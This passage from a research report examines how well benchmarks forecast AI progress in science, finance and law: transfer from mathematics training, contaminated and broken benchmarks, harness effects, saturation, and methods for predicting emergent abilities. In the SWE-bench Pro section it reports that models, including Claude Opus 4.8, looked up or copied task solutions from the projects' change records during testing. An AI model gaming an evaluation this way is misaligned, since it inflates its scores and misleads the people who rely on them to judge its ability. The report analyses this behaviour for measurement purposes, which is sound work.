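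| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |

The planning result makes Huan and colleagues' transfer look larger than it probably was. The same untrained model scored 10.7% in their test and 54.3% in the later one, so much of the apparent gain may come from how they tested it. Their transfer index divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, and they report 79.6% for this model. Replacing 10.7% with 54.3% lowers the index to about 14%. The science gain doesn't have this problem because the two studies' starting scores almost match.

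Transfer also depended on the model. Qwen improved in science in both studies, but Gemma got slightly worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had more to gain from any first round of post-training. Gemma may therefore be the better guide to how more mathematics training affects commercial models, which have already had plenty of post-training. But Gemma hardly improved in mathematics either, so it had little to transfer.

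Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. After mathematics training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies across repeated attempts at a question, down from 3.24. This would help in fields that need the favored strategies and hurt in fields that need others. On one task in a test of software tool use, the untrained model made a single correct request. The trained model made the same request but failed because it then invented further conversation and repeated it. Qwen's overall score on the test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

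Yin and colleagues separated the subject of the training from the kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, with either a program or AI model checking answers against a key, or a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
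| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, preferred answers | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training didn't improve the science score, and training on many subjects, mostly in science and engineering, lowered it. The drop was only nine of 198 questions and could be due to chance. The apparent gain from conversation training is also doubtful, because the science scores were 41.9% and 42.9% with two smaller reward models.

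Programming improved by about 24 points whether the model trained on mathematics or conversation, which seems to favor the deep view that there is one underlying ability. But it could also mean that almost any reinforcement learning brings out programming skills the model acquired in pre-training. Conversation improved most when the model trained on it directly, which fits the contingent view better. These experiments suggest that mathematics training can help with science but often doesn't. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found only limited gains outside mathematics.

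### Does training carry over into or out of law and finance?

Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on legal data alone raised their largest model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 65.6% to 73.2%. Its score on C-Eval, a Chinese test of many subjects, rose from 65.0% to 70.7%. They suggest that legal training strengthened logical reasoning that mathematics also requires.

That would support the deep view, but the experiment had no comparison model trained on something other than law. Yin and colleagues' conversation training also raised a MATH500 score by 7.6 points, the same gain as the legal training. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and starting scores differ, but the result shows that a gain of this size needn't come from legal logic. Training in one field can also lower scores in another, as it did when the legal model Thomson scored lower on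 programming.

The best evidence of transfer into law and finance comes from a 27-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues trained on medical tasks. They tested it on the hardest half of PRBench without training it on any legal or financial tasks. Its score rose by 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. The average gain was 6.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on medical tasks with unrepaired rubrics. On ProfBench, which has 40 report-writing tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, the gains were 8.0 and 4.7 points.

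Medical facts can't explain much of an improvement in finance. The model more likely learned to write specific, complete answers and avoid mistakes that rubrics penalize. These skills are useful in any profession, but they may matter more on these tests than in practice, because both tests use rubrics and the same AI marker. The result supports a position between the deep and contingent views, in which fields share some skills and developers still have to pay for the rest.

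### Was Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill a by-product?

Anthropic described the cyber skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as a by-product of general training. Hacking is closely related to programming, which Anthropic had been working on for years, so this is not as clear a case of an untargeted capability as it looks. Finding a security flaw requires reading code, working out how a program behaves and testing the result, and a model practices all of these when it learns to fix bugs. Also, a program can often check whether an attempt worked.

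The skill may not have been trained deliberately, but it appeared in an area close to one of the most heavily targeted fields. It is therefore good evidence that training transfers between neighboring fields, but only weak evidence that training on programming will improve performance in insurance law. Cheng and colleagues found that even a small change in training can have this local effect. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its score on programming contests from 23.6% to 30.2%, but slightly lowered its score on using software tools.

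The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, can measure how well a model hacks, but its tests can't show where the skill came from. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a similar model on much less code and compare the two, which would be very expensive. Even without that comparison, forecasters can learn from this case to look first at the fields closest to those that developers are already training for.

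### What order do the causes predict?

The table scores each field from 1 to 3, where 3 means the cause favors early progress. The scores are rough judgments. "Science" here means work a model can do and check on a computer.

| Cause | Science | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to verify | 3: proofs and simulations | 2: calculations, but not judgments about value | 1: citations and some outcomes, but not most arguments |
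| Developers buy expert data and environments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Work needs little private context | 3: the problem often contains the facts | 1: company files and unrecorded assumptions | 1: client files and unrecorded reasoning |
| Skills transfer from mathematics and code | 2: mixed results in experiments | 2: likely for calculations and spreadsheets, but untested | 1: less overlap, also untested |
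| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The predicted order is science, then finance, then law. The order stays the same however the causes are weighted, because science scores at least as high as finance in every row, and finance at least as high as law. The gap between finance and law is less certain because it depends on verification and on transfer from mathematics, and none of the experiments above trained a model on mathematics and then tested it on legal or financial work.

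Laboratory science would score much lower because experiments are slow and expensive to repeat, so it could easily advance after finance. The prediction fits the earlier results only loosely. In the MIT survey, law came last, but finance was slightly ahead of science. On GDPx, law and finance both scored close to zero. These results were known when the fields were scored, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence for the prediction.

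Spending could change the order fastest. All three fields have the same score for spending in the table because there are no comparable figures, but OpenAI already has a team dedicated to law. If developers bought many more legal tasks with good rubrics, law could overtake finance even though legal work is harder to check.

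## Why do gains on targeted benchmarks predict the next field poorly?

When a model's score rises on a targeted benchmark, the model has usually become both more capable and better at that particular test. Only the gain in capability helps in a field that nobody is measuring, and a published score doesn't show how much of the increase comes from it. Developers spend the most on the tests that forecasters also watch, so the most readily available scores are often the hardest to interpret.

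### A 20-point gain in which 5 points carry over

Suppose a model scores 50% on a programming benchmark, and its successor scores 70% a year later. Suppose 5 of those 20 points come from better general ability, and the other 15 come from practice on the test's format, such as learning what the marking program accepts. Suppose also that the older model succeeded at 20% of tasks in insurance law, which no developer is working on, and that general ability helps equally in both fields.

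In the logistic model, a rise in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor in every field. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to ability sees the odds go from 50:50 to 70:30, a factor of 2.33. Ability really took them only to 55:45, a factor of 1.22. In insurance law the odds start at 20:80, or 0.25, and each factor gives a different forecast:

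| Invented example | All 20 points credited to ability | Only 5 points credited to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in insurance law after a year | 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 | 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.31 |
| Success in insurance law after a year | 37% | 23% |
| Time from the start until success reaches 50% | 1.6 years | 6.9 years |

The forecaster expects a gain of 17 points in insurance law, but the real gain is about 3 points. The error in the date is worse, because the forecaster overestimates progress again in every later year. An insurer that planned around the forecast in the first column would be ready five years too early.

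### Leaked answers and faulty questions

One source of extra points is *contamination*, when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, is especially exposed because its 500 tasks come from public software projects that many developers also use to train models. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests.

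OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The hidden tests often required details that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the problem but names its function something else will fail.

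OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID.

Leaked answers help a model more when the question is faulty. A model can't work out a function's name from a description that omits it, but it may remember the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a setting that the project added in a later version. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain the whole rise, because earlier models may also have solved some of the 31, but a gain that small is poor evidence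 of progress even in programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* independently audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

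A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with that many broken tasks. By the agents' count, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. At least 56 of the successes must have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Where the tests were too strict, models may have guessed or remembered what they required.

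Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, cites figures from Cursor, which makes programming software, showing that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

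If these second-hand figures are right, the lookups accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, yet removing them lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without them. So a model that copies an answer may still have the skill, and a forecaster who discarded every suspicious success would underestimate the model's ability.

Errors in a benchmark can also hold scores down. On FrontierMath, a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction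 or removal, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 62%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath but ranked in a similar order. The only before-and-after figures come from a marketing agency, Digital Applied, whose *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the update and 72.5% after it. That means about 13 more correct answers, but Epoch had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so luck or different test settings probably contributed. Someone who compared an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second would have seen an apparent breakthrough that came largely from the corrections.

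### Training on imitations of the test

A developer can train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. The method for making SWE-bench tasks is public. It takes a fix from a project's history, hides it, and uses the project's own tests to grade new attempts. A developer can apply this method to thousands of other projects and use the resulting tasks for reinforcement learning. The model will learn a lot of real programming, but it may also learn habits that help only in this format, such as guessing which function names a hidden test requires.

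Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the format is still public. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that private ones no longer separated the leading models about as often as public ones. But only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence.

The small Chinese model that beat GPT-5 on legal exam questions is a clearer case of a targeted score improving more than general ability. Its developers trained it on legal work beyond the exam, so the gain didn't come purely from test practice. Still, anyone who used the exam to predict performance in finance would have ranked it above GPT-5.

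A cleaner measurement would involve training two copies of one model, with imitations of a benchmark included in only one copy's training data, and then testing both on the benchmark and on unrelated work. That copy's lead on the benchmark minus its lead on unrelated work would be the 15 points in the invented example. Only a developer has the training data to do this for a frontier model.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

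A score can also jump because of the software that connects a model to a test, called a *harness*. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, models play unfamiliar puzzle games and have to work out how they function. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
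| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The better memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

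OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the same two memory features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup to keep comparisons fair.

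Each is right about a different use of the score. If a company's own software will give the model this kind of memory, the higher score better predicts what the model can do there. Measuring progress from one model to the next requires running both in the same harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, but the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain was still a very large 55 points, but 40% of the reported gain came from changing the harness. A forecaster who used the 92-point gain to predict progress in legal work would be assuming that law firms had made the same change to their software.

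### Scores that have stopped moving

Saturation leads to the opposite mistake, because a model's ability can keep rising while its benchmark score hardly changes. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and an unmeasured field has a difficulty of 4. If a model's ability rises from 3 to 4, its benchmark score goes from 95% to 98%, while its success rate in the other field goes from 27% to 50%. Someone watching only the benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped when the model was becoming useful in the other field.

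Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of their 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the random error expected in that gap. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or higher, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or higher.

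The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how the paper estimates error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 86%. The saturation index is 0.86 (high) if the test is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.05 (low) if all 400 are counted.

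Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice on their own data. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The index can also count a benchmark as saturated when scores are low. A benchmark on which five models are stuck near 40% would qualify if their scores were close enough, although a new training method might separate them again. When scores are near the top, the models may simply have mastered the task.

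Among the benchmarks in the study, larger ones tended to be less saturated and older ones more saturated. Of those over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, though this difference alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with written answers didn't stay useful longer than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, but differences in age make that comparison uncertain.

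Scores alone no longer provide information about models' ability once a benchmark is saturated, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the records of how models solved the tasks still do.

### Work that the test leaves out

Even a sound, secret and unsaturated test can measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A bar exam, for example, has high construct validity as a test of legal knowledge but lower validity as a test of whether someone can run a case. If model size largely drives scores, as Kearns's results suggest, scores on benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" may rise together partly because both favour bigger models, so the shared rise is weak evidence about either skill.

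Tests leave out important work partly because marking answers with a program is much cheaper than paying an expert, so designers tend to choose tasks that a program can mark. In FrontierMath, the model must submit a short piece of code that returns the answer in at most 30 seconds. This works well for testing whether a model can find a number or a formula, but it can't show whether the model would choose a worthwhile problem or write a proof that other mathematicians could follow.

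Automated grading can also miss faults that matter to a person using the work, which may be why METR's agents scored lower when METR graded their work as a whole. Models tend to improve fastest on the part of the job that the benchmark covers, because tasks that a program can grade are the easiest to train on.

Other tests, such as GDPval, remove some of the difficulty of real work by supplying all the facts, while a lawyer or analyst often has to find out which facts are missing.

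In laboratory biology, real work was harder to improve than test results suggested. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-release tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In a randomised trial published in 2026, mid-2025 models gave novices doing laboratory work no significant benefit on the main outcome.

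A model can know a laboratory procedure without being able to help a beginner carry it out. The beginner has to ask the right question, recognise a useful answer and handle the materials correctly, and a written test covers none of this. The trial is a limited guide to current models, which are much more capable, and its non-significant result doesn't prove that the benefit was zero. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone, though that combination may be closer to what a hospital or laboratory needs to predict.

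### Do new and private tests rise too?

Models often do well on questions their developers couldn't have seen, which they probably wouldn't if their gains came mostly from leaks and practice. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

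Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. The difference isn't statistically significant, and these runs used the version with errors, so they don't show that secret problems are easier. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. Five of the eight problems it had solved were among those Epoch kept from OpenAI.

Keeping questions secret doesn't rule out every shortcut. On one problem that no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but the problem was meant to test mathematical skill.

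Other results suggest that benchmark gains reflect some real progress. The 55-point rise on ARC-AGI-3 was measured on the same semi-private set of games with the same harness. Correcting FrontierMath changed the scores a lot but the order of the models only a little. Benchmarks in different subjects also tend to rank models similarly. Leaks and practice on one test would not easily produce all of these results.

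Benchmarks are a reasonable guide to how capable AI is overall. If models keep improving on several new, private tests in different subjects, run with the same settings each time, their successors will probably be better at most expert work that consists of reading, reasoning and writing. This helps an organisation decide whether to consider AI at all.

Gains on targeted benchmarks are a much poorer guide to which untested field will change next, because a mathematics or programming score doesn't measure how difficult insurance law is for AI. The private tests above also cover mathematics and puzzles, where answers are easy to check, so gains on them are better evidence about similar work than about negotiating a settlement.

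Dates are even harder to predict. In the invented example, the forecaster knew the field's difficulty exactly and misjudged only how much of one gain came from practice, yet that error moved the predicted date by more than five years.

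## Can a sudden gain be foreseen from earlier models?

Researchers can foresee some sudden gains from earlier models, but usually only a short way ahead and only for skills that already have a test. Their methods work best while new models improve in the same way as the old ones did. The best of the recent methods would have badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had improved in a different way.

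### Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

The dispute began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain certain skills abruptly as they get larger. On tests of these "emergent abilities", models did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. Such skills are hard to forecast because a model just below that size gets the same score as one far below it.

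Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jump. Many of the tests used all-or-nothing grading, and a metric that gave partial credit would show steady progress.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model needs every step right, and it has the same independent chance of success at each one. Its chance of completing the task is the per-step chance multiplied by itself 20 times:

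| Reliability per step | Steps right on average | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising the model's reliability per step from 70% to 80% is a large improvement, but it hardly changes the whole-task score. A slightly smaller gain, from 90% to 99%, raises the score by 70 points. This would look like a breakthrough to someone who saw only the whole-task scores, but someone who had scored the steps could have predicted it, because the whole-task score reaches 50% when reliability per step reaches about 96.6%. This is a good argument for partial grading of the kind SemiAnalysis tried on GDPx.

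The reply doesn't explain every jump, however. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a smooth metric. On two standard benchmarks, performance still stayed flat and then rose sharply. They also point out that people often care about the strict score.

Some jumps also seem to come from changes inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times and changing only the random starting values. Earlier work had found that these values could determine whether a model of a given size solved a task reliably or failed it completely, and that larger models succeeded more often. The 2026 study traces the jumps to the moment in training when a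 model learns which earlier words matter for the task. If frontier models behave like this too, the best forecast for some skills would be the probability that a model acquires them.

A sudden gain can be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small models, identical except for their starting values, as they learned to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Each model first developed a simpler mechanism for looking back one word. The order in which the models developed this mechanism almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the full skill (a rank correlation of 0.977). The mechanism typically appeared with about 15% of training still to go before the full skill emerged.

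The researchers then tested whether their rule could fail. They trained models on an artificial language in which looking back one word was useful for other reasons, and prevented them from learning the full skill. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule, based on how the mechanism works, gave none. Nobody has identified such a mechanism for contract review, so a law firm can't use this method. The result does suggest that an early sign can mislead when something other than the emerging skill can produce it.

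Researchers still disagree about how far the evidence settles whether sudden gains can be predicted. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), later studies showed that the apparent unpredictability came from the choice of metrics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats predictability as disputed, which fits the mixed evidence better.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

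Snell and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish a model that is about to succeed at a task from one that isn't, when both score at chance. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of development than an ordinary one, and training on more examples makes this happen even earlier.

The method needs a set of training examples for the task and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pre-training. It measures each checkpoint's progress by its pre-training loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word. The steps are:

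1. Fine-tune every checkpoint several times, with a different number of examples each time.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which the model starts to beat chance. The fitted curve is flat and then rises in a straight line: performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B. B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the take-off point.
3. Fit a curve to the way E changes with the number of examples, D. Snell and colleagues use E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C come from the data.
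4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without any fine-tuning.

In the simplest case, α is 1 and the curve is a straight line in log D:

| Examples (invented numbers) | Loss at which success begins |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.90 |
| 10, in the prompt only | 1.80 (forecast) |

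If the best current model has a loss of 1.88, it fails the task, but the forecast is that a successor with a loss below 1.80 will start to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that larger models had already begun to pass. They fitted it to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they also measured how far ahead the method worked:

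| Benchmark | Subject | Extra training compute between the last model used and the jump |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes this method as anticipating abilities "up to four times earlier", but the four refers to computing power, not time. If developers quadrupled the training compute of their best models every year, the method would give about a year's warning for MMLU and less than six months for CommonsenseQA. Once smaller models have started to succeed at a task, forecasts can span a much larger increase in compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

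The hardest test was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require training a larger model on the same data.

The method has a more basic problem with today's models because it measures progress only by pre-training loss. The checkpoints differed only in size and amount of pre-training, but reinforcement learning after pre-training can greatly improve a model at a task without changing that loss. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, so a forecast based on pre-training loss could miss the cause of the next jump.

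Pre-training loss can be a poor guide even without this complication. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. They didn't test fine-tuning, so their results cast doubt on one part of the method without showing that the whole method fails. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the method itself on models from 2025 or 2026.

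In principle, fine-tuning could also show which field comes next. A developer could fine-tune the same checkpoints on a few hundred tasks each from insurance law, auditing and chemistry, then see which field's take-off point was closest to the loss of its next model. Snell and colleagues didn't try this, and they warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. Much legal and financial work combines many skills.

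### Predicting a task from a few abilities

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) trained no models. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the computing power used in training, but developers differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues therefore measured capability directly, using public scores.

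"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected results for 77 open models on standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis, the technique behind Epoch AI's "Claudiness", to reduce them to three abilities. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The other two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. The paper then fitted the logistic model to a new task, using a weighted sum of the three abilities instead of a single ability.

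Suppose results from many weak models show that the log-odds of success on a task equal general ability + 2 × programming ability − 5. These numbers are invented, and reasoning ability doesn't affect the result in this example. A weak model with a general ability of 1 and a programming ability of 0.5 has log-odds of −3 and succeeds 5% of the time. Two new models both have a general ability of 2. The one with a programming ability of 1.5 should succeed 50% of the time, and the one with 0.5 only 12%. A forecaster who used only general ability would have expected the same success rate from both.

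Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then predicting the results of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts based on training compute, even though most of the weaker models did badly on the tasks. With so many models, the apparent jumps showed up as steep but smooth curves. Earlier studies often had about five models, too few to tell a steep curve from a jump.

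The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from weaker models' results and ordinary benchmark scores. Programming ability had a large weight in this forecast, which is the kind of information a forecaster needs about a new field. But the researchers held out only the top tenth of models for testing, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

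Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tests because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results. The test covers only four months, though, and ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. The study looked mainly at models with simple prompts and left the use of heavy computing while a model is answering to later work.

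If the first ability mainly reflects model size, as Kearns's results suggest, the formulas may stop working when developers find another way to improve models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statistical objections to similar earlier methods, for example that some require the underlying abilities to be unrelated.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a later test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, though it is indirect because they predicted scores from pre-training compute, not from other benchmarks. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of models' scores at each level of compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, with the last period ending in March 2025.

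On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Too many new models scored above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. The result on the other four is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it and still be off by only two points. A second measure, which penalises such curves, was also stable, but most of the periods were only three months long, and the researchers checked only levels of compute they had already seen.

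The exceptions matter more for predicting which fields will see new capabilities. On a test of broad knowledge, models scored almost as well after pre-training alone as the best models did after post-training, but post-training raised scores a lot in mathematics and instruction-following. So the forecasts went out of date in the areas where developers had found ways to improve models without more pre-training. If developers find equally good ways to train models on legal or financial tasks, forecasts based on past models will probably be too low there too.

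These results don't provide a dependable forecasting tool. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes it as a challenge to reliably predict how task performance grows with scale.

### Reading how models solve tasks they already pass

Two models can both get full marks on an easy test while one works far more skilfully than the other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, asks whether the records of their work, called transcripts, show which of them will do better on harder tasks. The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and reconstructs past forecasts in these steps:

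1. It groups models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year serve as references for predicting those from the next.
2. It counts a task as saturated if the three best reference models all solve it. The rest are the hard tasks.
3. It measures every model's true ability on the hard tasks with a version of the logistic model, but hides the new models' results from the forecast.
4. It gives an AI judge two correct solutions to the same saturated task, from two different models, and asks which model is more capable. The judge sees each pair in both orders.
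5. It uses the reference models, whose abilities it knows, to convert the judge's preferences into differences in ability.

For example, suppose the judge prefers the better of two reference models 62% of the time (a log-odds of 0.5) when their abilities differ by 1 unit. If the judge prefers a new model to one of the references 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1), the new model should be about 2 units more capable than that reference.

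This pairwise judging reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26 across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, a factor of 5.3. Squaring exaggerates the improvement. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that each new model is only as good as the average reference model. A forecaster who expected the past rate of progress to continue would probably have beaten it too.

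The researchers tried cheaper methods, such as asking the judge to rate one solution at a time from 1 to 10, or counting features like length and expressions of doubt. Over all four fields, none was significantly better than the baseline. Even pairwise judging was significantly better in only two fields when each field stood alone:

| Field | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, pairwise judging | Significant improvement? |
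|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |

In coding and cybersecurity, models work through many steps with software tools, which gives the judge more to compare than a science answer does. The study can't separate the effect of this format from the effect of the subject, because all of its coding tasks use the format and none of its science tasks do.

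The advantage also depends on what counts as saturated. Under the study's main definition, weaker models still fail some of the saturated tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that all 16 reference and new models in a period had solved, pairwise judging's error was about half the baseline's, rather than a fifth. It remained useful in coding and cybersecurity, but in science its error was 18% higher than the baseline's. Real saturation looks more like this stricter definition, so the one-fifth figure is probably too optimistic.

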